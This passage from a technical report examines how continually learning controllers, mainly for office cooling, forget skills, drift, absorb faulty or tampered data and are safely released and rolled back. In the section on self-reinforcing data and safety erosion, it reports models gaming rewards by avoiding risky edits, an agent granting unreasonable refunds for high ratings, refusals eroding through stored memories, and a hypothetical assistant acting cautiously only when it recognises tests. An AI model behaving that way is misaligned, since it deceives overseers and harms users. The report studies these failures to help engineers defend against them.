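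In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four kinds of parking in turn, for 500,000 steps each, starting with perpendicular spaces. With two of the three learning methods, success at perpendicular parking dropped sharply when training moved to diagonal spaces. The third method trained from a store of the latest million steps, and its performance held until about step 1.25 million, when new data had pushed out half the records of perpendicular parking.

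When the researchers mixed the four tasks at random, all three methods did about as well on each task as when trained on it alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity to learn all four tasks, and the order of the data caused the loss in performance.

This suggests a simple defence called replay, which keeps old cases and mixes them into later training. For the office, keeping a year's 960 decisions from hot afternoons under high load would make the 30-day store only 11 percent larger. The operator should choose what to keep by situation rather than by date, and make sure each round of training includes some of the rare cases.

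Another defence makes important parameters harder to change. It adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

L = L_new + Σᵢ (λ/2)Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the earlier training, Fᵢ estimates how much the old skill depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Nolle and colleagues tried this on one of the methods that forgot quickly. The average change in performance on earlier tasks, where zero means no loss, improved from −0.904 to −0.764 at best. Raising λ tended to make new tasks harder to learn.

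### When old cases mislead

Replay assumes that old cases still describe the plant. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate how much heat a chiller removes at one setting, using an average of n_old old measurements and another of n_new recent ones. Each measurement has random error with standard deviation σ, and the chiller's true output has changed by M since the old ones. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the best weight for the old average as

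β = (σ²/n_new)/(M² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new).

With 10,000 old measurements, 100 new ones and σ = 10 kW, the old average should get 99 percent of the weight if nothing has changed. It should get about half if the output has fallen by 1 kW, and only 1 percent if the output has fallen by 10 kW.

Yang and colleagues then tested different stores on a simulated walking robot that kept learning as its motors changed. The table gives the robot's average score after the change; higher is better.

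| Change to the robot | Latest 10,000 records | Full history | Store chosen for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently lose half their strength | 323 | 177 | 387 |
| One motor permanently fails | 404 | 232 | 418 |
| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 290 | 481 | 484 |
| No change | 735 | 936 | 816 |

Discarding old records helped after large permanent changes but hurt when the old conditions returned. It also hurt after a permanent 40 percent loss of motor strength, so even a substantial change may not justify discarding all the old records. Because weather recurs, the office operator has a strong reason to keep summer records.

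Detecting a change is easier than deciding which data to discard. After the motors permanently lost half their strength, the researchers' detector found the change one episode later in all five runs. Their rule for choosing between recent data and all the data made the better choice in only three of those five runs, and in 19 of 24 runs overall.

*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a real office building that faced both problems in early 2025. In January, the students who used the office moved out, and heat lamps replaced the warmth they had given off. The researchers therefore retrained both their model of the building and the controller on data from after the change, about a month of winter weather. On 11 March, which was much warmer, the room rose above its target temperature and the controller shut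 the cooling off. The retraining data had not covered such warm weather. This is not strictly forgetting, but keeping only the last 30 days of data would leave the same gap.

Their solution is useful for other operators. They kept the building model trained on recent data, but retrained the controller in it on all the historical data. The controller was therefore trained on a wide range of past conditions in a model of the building as it now was. On the days they report after the retraining, the room temperature stayed close to the upper limit, as intended, without unnecessary cooling.

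### Protected tests for old skills

To detect forgetting before hot weather returns, engineers need a test set of old cases that they never use for training. The office operator could set aside five of last summer's twenty hot afternoons and run each new version through them in a simulator. If a new version lets the rooms get warmer than the previous version did on the same afternoons, it has probably forgotten some of what the previous version had learned about hot weather.

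Five afternoons are enough to reveal a large loss but not to prove that the controller is safe. Even if it passes all five, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its failure rate is 45 percent per afternoon. The result also depends on how well the simulator represents the building in hot weather.

Test results can also control how much replay the training uses. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) describes a heart-scan program that checks its performance on earlier tasks after every round of training. It averages how far each score has fallen below its best value, and if that average rises, it gives old cases more weight in the next round. This saves effort when the program forgets little. But scores used to adjust training are no longer an independent check, so the operator needs another test set for the final decision.

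Knowledge of the plant may also be easier to preserve than the policy itself. Bekal, Ghareeb and Pujari (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control*, trained a model of a simulated heat pump with a penalty for forgetting earlier configurations. When the heat pump returned to its first configuration, a new policy needed only five training episodes to perform well. But an operator who waits for the heat wave before retraining would have to run those episodes in the conditions where mistakes matter most.

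### Self-reinforcing data

A controller's actions affect the conditions it meets next, and therefore its future training data, so a small error can become a lasting one. Suppose the office controller cools the building before work each morning, using the amount it delivered last month plus a 2 percent safety margin. If the log records the amount delivered as the amount needed, the margin compounds, and after twelve months the controller delivers 27 percent more cooling than at the start. The rooms could still be within limits, and the records would make it look as if the building needs all of that cooling.

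Wang and colleagues distinguish this kind of change in the data, which the policy causes, from natural changes in the environment. They also note that optimisation tends to select actions whose results a model predicts too favourably. Trying such an action may produce data that corrects the model. But if the error makes a good action look bad, the controller avoids that action, and the logs continue to lack the data that could correct the error.

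The coding model that Jackson and colleagues retrained also learned to avoid unfavourable evidence. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. So it began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which left fewer records of how such edits turned out. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

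A single misleading success can teach a controller the wrong behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by a language model that stored its past cases and looked them up later, while its parameters stayed fixed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the model granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its results on a safety test, stable until then, collapsed at round 60. In related tests, models gave no unsafe responses without memories, and telling models with such memories to treat them as references rather than rules reduced unsafe responses from 71.8 to 51.4 percent on average.

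An operator can look for self-reinforcement by checking whether the records are becoming less varied. For each situation, the software can report how often the controller chose each action and how often it handed the decision to someone else. Records can also become less varied because the controller has found the best action and is rightly using it more, so the operator has to test some of the rarely chosen actions to tell whether there is a fault.

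The best defence is a source of data that the learned controller doesn't influence. The cooling trials described earlier provided a regular comparison by alternating daily between the learned and the conventional controller. Using the conventional controller one day in ten might be enough for an office, but this would sacrifice some energy savings and provide data from only about two hot afternoons a year. The log should also keep measured values separate from the controller's own estimates, so that the estimates are never used as training labels.

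A controller trained on an earlier controller's records can also learn its behaviour. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) examines a simulated heating controller whose data store starts with 1,440 records from a wasteful schedule, which heated the water to about 77 °C during working hours when the best setting was about 37 °C. The researchers suspected a lasting bias and set up a test that trains the same controller from an empty data store and compares the results. An operator could run this comparison in a simulator before reusing old records.

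### Faulty sensors and deliberate tampering

A false reading affects a locked controller only while the fault lasts, unless the controller keeps the reading in memory. In a learning controller, the effect can persist after the repair. Suppose a room sensor slowly drifts until it reads 1 °C too low. A room at 25.5 °C then appears to be at 24.5 °C, so the log records a room that is too warm as acceptable, and the controller learns to cool too little. Replacing the sensor corrects later readings, but the controller's parameters still reflect the months of faulty data.

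Accurate readings can also mislead. Wang and colleagues point out that measurements taken at different times can each be plausible but together describe a state that never existed. If the log pairs the 14:05 water temperature with the 13:55 power reading, the controller may learn a false relationship between them. The heat lamps in the real office building caused a related problem without any sensor fault. The building model still included the heat that the students had given off, so it overestimated the room temperature. The controller kept cooling even when the room was below its upper limit, and the researchers didn't correct this until 7 March.

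Physics-based checks can expose many such errors. Suppose 10 kilograms of water a second flow through the chiller and cool by 5 °C. The chiller is removing about 210 kW of heat. If its compressor uses 40 kW, the cooling tower should give off about 250 kW. A 1 °C error in a water temperature sensor could lower the calculated heat removal to 168 kW, leaving a gap of 42 kW between the expected and measured heat at the tower. The cumulative-sum test can track that gap and detect slow drift. The check works only if the measurements are independent, and it usually doesn't identify which sensor is wrong.

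Deliberate tampering is harder to assess than chance sensor failure because an attacker can choose which readings to falsify and when. Operators can use maintenance records to estimate how often sensors fail, but they have no comparable figure for attacks. The effects of an attack can also outlast the attacker's access if the controller has already been trained on the false data.

Little measured evidence exists on tampering with plant controllers' training data, but experiments with language models show how weak a learned system's own judgement can be. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in software projects and gave them to six models. The best model rejected only 7.3 percent of the samples. When explicitly told to check for danger, it rejected 69 percent.

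The operator therefore needs protection outside the controller. Sensors and logs should require authentication, and the people who can change training data shouldn't be the only ones who approve the result. Holding records for, say, two weeks before training gives staff time to find faults but delays adaptation. Limiting how much one day's data can change the parameters reduces the damage from a brief fault or attack, but not from a slow one. The operator should also record which data each version of the controller was trained on. If a sensor turns out to have been wrong since May, engineers can go back to the last version trained on sound data and retrain from there.

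### Whether learning erodes safety behaviour

These mechanisms could cause a system to gradually lose its safe behaviour without anyone attacking it or wanting the change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made this argument about language models in January 2026. Training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but that behaviour depends on the same parameters that later learning changes, so a system can lose its safe behaviour in the same way that it can lose a skill.

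The essay illustrates this with the hypothetical coding assistant mentioned earlier:

- It learns more about attacks from conversations with legitimate security researchers, so an earlier test of its dangerous knowledge becomes outdated.
- Users object to refusals, often for good reasons, and the assistant learns that giving in usually pleases them.
- It learns to recognise tests and behaves more cautiously during them than in ordinary use.

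These cases are hypothetical. They show how erosion could occur, but not how likely or how fast it is, and the essay states that large-scale continual learning had not yet reached the leading models. The closest real event to the example of refusals is the GPT-4o update, in which a reward for pleasing users made a model worse. But OpenAI trained that version separately and released it as a batch update.

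Shao and colleagues provide experimental evidence for the general claim. They trained two small open models for 200 steps on coding tasks the models had set themselves, and tested the models' safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually. A related model also became less safe, although its training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised that model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

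Stored experience had a larger effect in a coding agent with fixed parameters. After the agent summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary software tasks, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. A reminder to treat the lessons only as references raised it to 66.9 percent. These results are strong evidence that harmless data can teach harmful behaviour, but they come from laboratory tests of language models that did not learn from real users.

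For controllers, the nearest evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm learned to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The rule about the mug never changed, but a controller trained with a standard safety method began tipping it more often when the task switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned later.

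This loss came suddenly after a change of task rather than gradually, which shows that a controller can fail to apply a safety rule in new circumstances. The researchers also tried a method that protected old parameters and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation. It avoided the jump in violations but completed only 14 percent of tasks, compared with 85 percent for the standard method, so it may have avoided violations partly by doing less of its job.

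The results were better in a simpler test, where a running robot lost and regained legs while keeping to a speed limit. The combined method cut violations by 95 percent compared with ordinary learning, but its reward was 22 percent lower. Protecting the parameters without the penalty cut violations by only 13 percent. Erosion is therefore not inevitable, but preserving general skill does little for safety unless the score also penalises violations.

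All these robots learned in simulation, the programs had information about when the task had changed, and the safety rules allowed occasional violations. No experiment here shows gradual erosion in a real plant controller during service. A plant controller's shield can also be a separate program that training can't overwrite, a protection that a chat model's refusals lack. Training can still produce behaviour that exploits errors in the shield, and it can remove cautious behaviour that the shield doesn't enforce.

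Early cooling in the office is one such habit. Suppose it uses 20 kWh a day and prevents overheating on the year's 20 hot days. If the stored data covers only 30 winter days, stopping early cooling appears to save 600 kWh and do no harm, so training will tend to remove it. The controller then loses a safety margin even though every record is accurate.

Comparing each version only with the one before can miss this kind of loss. If the operator lets each monthly update lower the hot-weather test score by up to one percentage point, the controller could lose twelve points in a year and still pass every comparison. The operator should keep the original version's results as a fixed reference and require every later version to meet them.

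## Releasing an update and reusing evidence from the old version

A new version that passes the fixed hot-weather test goes through several more steps before it controls the building every day. Each step exposes faults that the previous one couldn't, and the new version gets real control only near the end. In the table, "candidate" means the new version.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
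|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the candidate | Whether all later results come from the same version | Anything about performance |
| 2. Test it on fixed cases, one situation at a time | Lost skills, and losses that a better average hides | Failures in situations without cases; errors in the simulator |
| 3. Test policy, monitor, shield and fallback together | Alarms that no longer suit the policy; failed handovers | Faults that appear only on the real equipment |
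| 4. Run it in shadow mode | Crashes, late answers and odd choices on live readings | The results of its own actions |
| 5. Give it a small share of control | Real results and frequent failures | Rare failures; seasons it hasn't met |
| 6. Widen its use | Rarer failures; effects of many copies acting at once | Failures too rare for the record so far |
| 7. Keep the old version ready | Whether staff can restore it, if they practise | Whether the plant will be in a state it can handle |

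### Freezing the candidate and testing it on fixed cases

To freeze a candidate, engineers stop all training and record exactly what they are about to test, including the stored memory, settings, shield and sensor software as well as the parameters. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating AI systems in which evaluators record the configuration that produced each piece of evidence and set the pass mark before they see any results. Nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions, but these two rules take little effort to follow. If engineers correct a fault during shadow mode, they have a new candidate and must repeat every earlier test that the correction could affect.

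Results on the fixed cases need to be reported separately for each situation. Suppose the candidate cuts failures from 100 to 60 in 100,000 replayed decisions in ordinary weather, but raises them from 12 to 20 in 48 decisions with a chiller out of service. Total failures fall from 112 to 80, although the candidate is worse in the situation where the old version already had the higher failure rate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots, advises against releasing an update just because its average score has improved.

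Fixed test cases also become weaker evidence each time engineers use them to choose between candidates. If 20 candidates are all slightly too weak, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Zhou and colleagues therefore call for fresh evidence, or a statistical correction, when earlier test results have influenced later candidates.

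### Testing the parts together

A new policy that makes fewer dangerous proposals can still make the whole system less safe if the shield stops a smaller share of them. Suppose the old policy makes ten dangerous proposals in 100,000 decisions and the shield stops nine, so one reaches the plant. The new policy makes only five in the same number of decisions, but the shield stops only two, so three reach the plant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that good test results for one model don't show that the system around it behaves correctly.

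Zhou and colleagues recommend assessing the policy, the processing of its readings, the monitor and the fallback controller as one system. A new policy leads the plant into different states, so an alarm threshold chosen for the old policy may be too high or too low. Engineers have to set it again with data from the updated system. If they raise it only because the new version triggers too many alarms, they may hide a real decline in safety.

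The fallback needs a new test for the same reason. In the earlier example, a room warmed by 0.04 °C a minute, and the fallback had to take over at 24.2 °C or below because it needed up to 20 minutes to act. If the new policy sometimes lets a room warm by 0.08 °C a minute, the room can gain 1.6 °C in that time, so the unchanged fallback has to take over at 23.4 °C or below.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the candidate receives the live readings and the software records its choices, but the old version keeps control. This tests the candidate on current sensor data, including missing and delayed values that a simulator may not reproduce. It also shows whether the candidate responds in time. If the two versions disagree on 3 percent of decisions, staff have about nine cases a day to examine, and they can start with those where the shield would have blocked the candidate's choice.

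The main limitation of shadow mode is that the candidate never faces the results of its own choices. Suppose it no longer cools the building early on hot days. At three in the afternoon the rooms are still comfortable, because the old version cooled them at noon. The log shows a disagreement at noon and sensible choices at three, but not the overheated building that the candidate would have faced. The operator therefore shouldn't add the 8,640 decisions from a trouble-free month in shadow mode to the candidate's record of failure-free control.

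### The jolt at handover

When control passes from one version to another, the action can jump even if both versions are sound. Many controllers have a memory term that adds up past errors, so that they can hold a steady output when the error is zero. A simple one sets the cooling as

u = Ke + I,

where e is how far the room is above its target, K is the response to the present error, and I is the memory term. Suppose the old version holds the room exactly at its target with 60 percent cooling. Since e is zero, the whole 60 percent comes from I. If the new version takes over with an empty memory, its first output is zero, and the cooling stops on a hot afternoon.

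Shadow mode can cause the opposite problem. If the candidate's target temperature is 0.2 °C lower than the old version's, its outputs can't remove the resulting error. If I rises by 5 percentage points per degree of error at each five-minute step, it gains one point per step. Starting from 60 percent, the candidate's output would reach full cooling after 40 steps, a little over three hours.

Engineers can prevent the jump by setting the new memory at the moment of handover to

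I₀ = u_old − Ke.

If the room is 0.5 °C above target, K is 20 percentage points per degree and the old output is 60 percent, then I₀ is 50 percent and the first new output is also 60 percent. A neural network may have no single memory term to set. The operator can then shift gradually from the old output to the new one, for example over an hour, by blending the two. This works for fan speeds, but not when the average of two good actions is a bad one. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average steers straight into it, so the shield has to check the blended action too.

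Switching frequently between two controllers can also make a system unstable, even if each is stable on its own. Let x be the error in room temperature and y the error in water temperature. Under the old version, the next x is 2y and the next y is 0. Under the new one, the next x is 0 and the next y is 2x. Running alone, either version removes every error within two steps. But if they alternate at every step, starting with the old one and a water error of 1, the error doubles each time, to 2, then 4, then 8. An operator comparing two versions should therefore switch between them daily, as in the cooling trials, rather than at every decision.

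It makes sense to switch to the updated controller on a mild morning, when a sudden disturbance does little harm, and to watch it closely for the next few hours. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing immediately after an update, because later averages can hide failures from that period. An operator may leave the first two hours out of a comparison of energy use, but should still include any failure from those hours in the safety record.

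### The first share of control and wider use

An operator with one building can run the new version on some days, and an operator with many buildings can start with a few of them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous vehicles, suggest a phased release partly because the full effect of changing a learned component is hard to predict. They add that several versions may then be in service at once, so the operator also has to check how they interact. For example, if two buildings share a chilled-water plant and the new version in one draws more water, the other may overheat. Comparing the two buildings would then make the new version look better than it is.

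Failure-free operation at one stage of a release can support moving to the next, by the method Bishop and colleagues used for growing fleets, but only if conditions are similar. After an April release, the operator can therefore let the old version handle hot afternoons at first, though this adds handovers between versions on the days when the building is under most strain.

### What rollback restores

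To roll back, the operator needs the old parameters together with the memory, settings, monitor and shield that went with them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates the claim that the rollback mechanism works, which engineers can demonstrate step by step, from the claim that one version is as safe as another, which they need a comparison of test results to support.

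A rollback restores only the software. Suppose the candidate has let the rooms reach 27 °C. Staff can reload the old version in seconds, but the walls stay warm for hours, and the old version may have little record of controlling rooms above 25 °C. It may be safer to give control to the fallback until the building has cooled, then restore the old version.

Some changes to the plant last much longer. If the candidate started a chiller 12 times a day instead of three, it added 270 starts in a month, and the compressor wear remains after a rollback. Zhou and colleagues note that returning to an earlier policy can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. Luo and colleagues add in their survey of self-improving robots that calibration can shift during practice. The old version's good record comes from before this wear, so the operator should treat a rollback as another release, with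 close monitoring and some repeated tests.

### How often an operator can update

A small release exposes bad faults quickly. A candidate that fails in 1 percent of decisions has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in its first 300, which take just over a day. Smaller differences take much longer to detect.

Suppose the old version is known to fail in 0.1 percent of decisions, and the operator wants to detect a candidate that fails in 0.2 percent. The operator accepts a 5 percent chance of rejecting a candidate that is as good as the old version, and wants an 80 percent chance of catching one that is twice as bad. If p₀ and p₁ are the two failure rates, the number of decisions required is about

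n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5 and 80 percent chances. The formula gives about 8,000 decisions, or four weeks at 288 a day. The operator would expect eight failures at the lower rate and 16 at the higher one, and would reject the candidate if it failed 13 or more times. Because failures come in whole numbers, the actual chances of rejection are about 6.5 percent at the lower rate and 81 percent at the higher one.

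Four weeks is close to the minimum. If the operator has to estimate the old failure rate from a record of the same length, the comparison takes about 18,500 decisions, or 64 days, for each version. If failures come in groups of three because a warm room stays warm for several readings, the original four weeks become twelve. Hot afternoons under high load produce 960 decisions a year, so collecting 8,000 takes more than eight years.

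With daily updates, no version is assessed at that level. Each version makes 288 decisions, with 0.3 expected failures at the lower rate and 0.6 at the higher one. One day's record can reliably reveal only a rise to about 1 percent, ten times the old rate. If each update raised the failure rate by 1 percent of its previous value, the rate would double in 70 days, and no daily test would be likely to detect the increase. Pooling four weeks of records gives the average failure rate of 28 versions, which may be lower than the current version's rate.

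More buildings shorten the wait, but not in proportion to their number. Twenty-eight similar buildings make 8,000 decisions in a day, but all in the same weather, so those decisions provide less evidence than 8,000 spread over many days.

The risks of individual releases also add up when releases are frequent. Zhou and colleagues apply a standard rule that the probability of at least one safety violation over several rounds is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each round. If each release has a 1 percent chance of causing a violation, the chance of at least one violation from twelve releases a year is at most 12 percent. With 365 releases, the sum is above 100 percent, so the rule no longer gives a useful limit.

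Bloomfield and colleagues point out that keeping the old version can be the greater risk, for instance when it has a critical flaw. Not every update therefore has to wait four weeks. If the present version fails in 2 percent of decisions, it would produce about 160 failures in another four weeks, while a replacement that fails in 0.2 percent would produce about 16. The operator can also show much sooner that the replacement is an improvement, because 150 decisions without a failure, about half a day's worth, give 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 2 percent.

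### Letting old evidence count in part

An operator who discards the old record at every update starts from nothing each time, but one who keeps all of it assumes that the update changed nothing important. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, published in August 2026, uses conservative Bayesian inference to find a position between the two. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The evidence consists of scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events, and the assessor starts with these beliefs:

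- There is an 80 percent chance that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- There is also an 80 percent chance that it fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 summer scenarios.
- There is a 90 percent chance that its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter. In support of this belief, the paper notes that 9 percent of summer scenarios are difficult, compared with 14 percent in winter.

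The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Many combinations of winter and summer failure rates fit the three beliefs. If x is the winter rate and y the summer rate, the probability of n_A winter scenarios and n_B summer scenarios without a failure is

L(x, y) = (1 − x)ⁿᴬ(1 − y)ⁿᴮ.

The method gives the lowest confidence that any of them allows. The paper reports that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions replace about 120 in the new ones, and that adding 1,000 winter scenarios to 200 summer ones raises the confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 percent.

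An earlier result suggests that those percentages are too high. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, derived a formula for the same type of problem. Let θ be the 80 percent, φ the 90 percent, ε the rate of 1 in 10,000 and p the rate of 1 in 1,000. When φ is larger than θ, and the old system could in principle never fail, the lowest confidence is

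C = G / (G + B).

Here G = (θ + φ − 1)L(ε, ε) covers the case where the new system meets the target, and B = (1 − φ)L(0, p) + (φ − θ)L(p, p) covers the cases where it narrowly misses.

With 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, this gives 84.7 percent instead of 89.9. We can check the lower figure with a set of beliefs that produces it. Suppose the assessor sees a 70 percent chance that the car's failure rate is exactly ε in both seasons, and a 10 percent chance of each of three other cases. In the first, the car never fails in winter and just misses the target in summer. In the second, it just misses the target in both seasons. In the third, it always fails in winter and fails at a rate of ε in summer. These beliefs satisfy all three of the paper's conditions, so a method that must report the lowest confidence those conditions allow can't report more than 84.7 percent.

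### When more old evidence stops helping

The next table applies the 2021 formula to the car, with 200 failure-free scenarios in summer. The first row uses the corresponding formula for a record without winter evidence.

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Lowest confidence | Effect on the summer scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% | None |
| 1,000 | 84.7% | About 160 fewer |
| 2,200 | 85.8% | About 260 fewer |
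| 5,600 | 82.7% | Almost none |
| 10,000 | 75.5% | About 490 more |

At first, winter successes raise the reported confidence because they make it less likely that the car is poor in both seasons. A very long run of successes suggests that the car is almost perfect in winter, and the three beliefs barely constrain how it would then perform in summer. They leave a 10 percent chance that summer is worse, and in the least favourable case, summer is worse exactly when winter is perfect. Ten thousand winter successes make that combination more plausible relative to the others, so the reported confidence falls.

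Salako and colleagues found the same pattern in a vehicle example with a stricter target. Without earlier evidence, the vehicle needs 75.5 million miles without a fatality to support 95 percent confidence that it meets the target. If there is 95 percent confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, their formula lowers the requirement to about 17 million miles after 460 million miles in the old conditions. After ten billion miles in the old conditions, however, the formula raises the requirement to about 112 million miles.

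Good records are still worth keeping despite the fall in confidence, which shows that the assessor has left out a belief, such as how the new system is likely to perform if the old one was excellent. Adding such a belief can remove the problem if there are good grounds for it. Salako and colleagues warn against choosing whichever beliefs give the most favourable answer.

### From changed conditions to changed software

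The 2026 paper keeps the car's software fixed and leaves updates to future work. The 2021 formula covers both cases if the assessor can justify a probability that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues contrast this with the safety standard IEC 61508, which accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider that too strict because a small change can cause a large loss of reliability but rarely does.

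Littlewood, Salako and colleagues studied what an assessor can claim about the reliability of a replacement system built to the same requirements as the old one (*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, 2020). In one example, the assessor is 99 percent confident that the old system fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 uses, and 90 percent confident that the new one is no worse. Before the new system is tested, the highest expected failure rate consistent with these beliefs is 11 percent. Ten successful tests reduce it to 0.5 percent, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1 percent.

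After that, further tests hardly lower the expected failure rate. It is still 0.1 percent after 10,000 successes, because the assessor has expressed no belief that either system is better than that. If the assessor also believes there is a 50 percent chance that the old system never fails, 10,000 successes lower the expected rate to about 0.004 percent. That belief would be hard to defend for a neural network controlling a building.

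They also found that an assumption that seems cautious can underestimate the failure rate. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the estimate for the old system as the starting belief for the new one. In one of their examples, this gives an expected rate of 0.9 failures per 100,000 uses after 100,000 successful tests, while the conservative figure is 2.6. The two differ because tests soon expose a very bad system but can miss a moderately bad one. If the old system might have been very bad, the update might have made it only moderately bad, and the new system could then pass the tests and still fail later.

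### Checking that the new version is no worse

The calculation depends on the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues discuss several grounds for this probability, which vary with the type of change. An added safety monitor that can only trigger a safe action should leave fewer dangerous failures than before. Repairing a known fault usually helps but sometimes introduces new faults, so the assessor's confidence should reflect how often similar repairs have made matters worse. The case is weaker for a retrained neural network than for an ordinary repair, because the new parameters can affect the network's behaviour on every input.

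The office operator could look at past updates. Suppose 18 of the last 20 were no worse than the version before. By the Beta update described earlier, the chance that the next will also be no worse is 19/22, or 86 percent. In the car example, that is too low for the old evidence to help. With φ at 86 percent, 1,000 old scenarios and 200 new ones support 81.8 percent confidence, slightly less than the new scenarios support alone. The old evidence helps only when φ is above about 87.5 percent.

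If 20 out of 20 updates had been good, the estimate would be 95 percent. But the operator has to check whether each update was worse before counting it. That takes at least four weeks per update at the level of detail used above, so daily updates would never provide this history.

Replaying the same cases through both versions gives more direct evidence. If the new version succeeds in all of 1,000 cases that the old one handled well, the operator can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3 percent of such cases. But that limit is three times the old version's failure rate of 0.1 percent. The operator can therefore rule out a large drop in reliability but not a doubling of the failure rate, so the claim that the new version is no worse still depends partly on judgement about what the engineers changed.

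### Marking which checks have lapsed

A failure-rate estimate is only part of the evidence for a system's safety, and an update affects some checks more than others. Srivastava proposes a register in which each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and whether each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the register marks the evidence according to the dependency and the size of the change:

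| Size of change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still applies. Evidence marked for a retest can support the present use until a deadline, but it can't justify wider use. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim. If nobody has listed a check's dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest, which gives engineers a reason to keep the list complete.

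For the office, an engineer might treat a retrained policy as a major change, a lower chiller capacity in the shield as a minor one, and a new temperature sensor of the same type as a patch. With plausible dependencies, the register would mark the evidence like this:

| Evidence | Retrained policy | New capacity value in the shield | New sensor of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on hot afternoons | Invalid | Retest | No effect |
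| False-alarm rate of the monitor | Retest | Review | Review |
| Shield's calculation of a safe cooling margin | Review | Retest | Review |
| Fallback's recovery from a warm room | Retest | Review | No effect |

The marks are only as reliable as the engineer's judgement. Installing a new sensor that reads 1 °C too low is more than a patch, so the engineer should check the calibration before classifying the change. The number of changed parameters is also a poor measure of an update's size, because a small change to a neural network can greatly alter some actions. It is safer to treat any retraining of the policy as a major change until tests show otherwise.

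Zhou and colleagues list what to retest after different kinds of change. After a change to the plant's dynamics or connections, engineers should check sensor errors, equipment limits, timing and the state at handover. After a change to a monitor or recovery procedure, they should check for missed dangers, response delays and whether recovery is still possible. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a related method that marks parts of a safety argument for reuse, recheck or revision.

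Some changes need little new evidence. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), which concerns AI programs that analyse data, requires only a proof of identical behaviour for changes that can't affect a decision, such as a new report format. It requires no new evidence for an added check that can only block a finding. That second rule doesn't carry over to a plant. Blocking a finding may do no harm, but blocking the start of a second chiller can cause the failure the check was meant to prevent.

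### Why live learning defeats the register

Live learning changes the policy 288 times a day. If each change counts as major, the evidence for the failure rate is always invalid. If each counts as minor, the controller needs 288 retests a day. Even if each counts as a patch, someone has to do 288 reviews a day.

Ignoring the small changes is dangerous too. In the earlier example of gradual instability, live learning raised the gain from 1.2 to the stability limit of 2.2 in about 2,300 steps, and no single step changed it by more than 0.1%. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't account for many small changes adding up and advises organisations to limit the total change.

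Such a limit should apply to the distance from the last version that engineers tested, not from the previous step. If they had tested gains from 1.0 to 1.4 and set the learning to stop at either end, the controller in that example would have reached 1.4 after about 240 steps, or 20 hours, while still stable. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a similar approach for changes too frequent to assess one by one, using continuous monitoring and acceptable parameter ranges.

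The operator then tests the whole permitted range instead of a single version. With one parameter, testing ten values may be enough. At ten values each, two parameters give 100 combinations and ten parameters give ten billion, which is far too many to test.

For a large network, the operator can let a copy of the controller learn from live readings while a locked version keeps control. At intervals of four weeks or longer, engineers freeze the copy and put it through the release steps as a batch update. This delays the benefit of learning. The copy also learns only from the results of the locked version's actions, so its data has the same gaps as that version's records.

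## What regulators permit and what operators do

European aviation officials say they will accept roughly the arrangement just described, in which a copy learns apart from the plant while a locked version keeps control. The US medical regulator and the EU's general law on AI are more permissive, and let a manufacturer change a system after sale without a new approval if it specified the change beforehand. Neither sets a numerical limit on how far or how fast a system may change itself.

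### Aviation and learning in service

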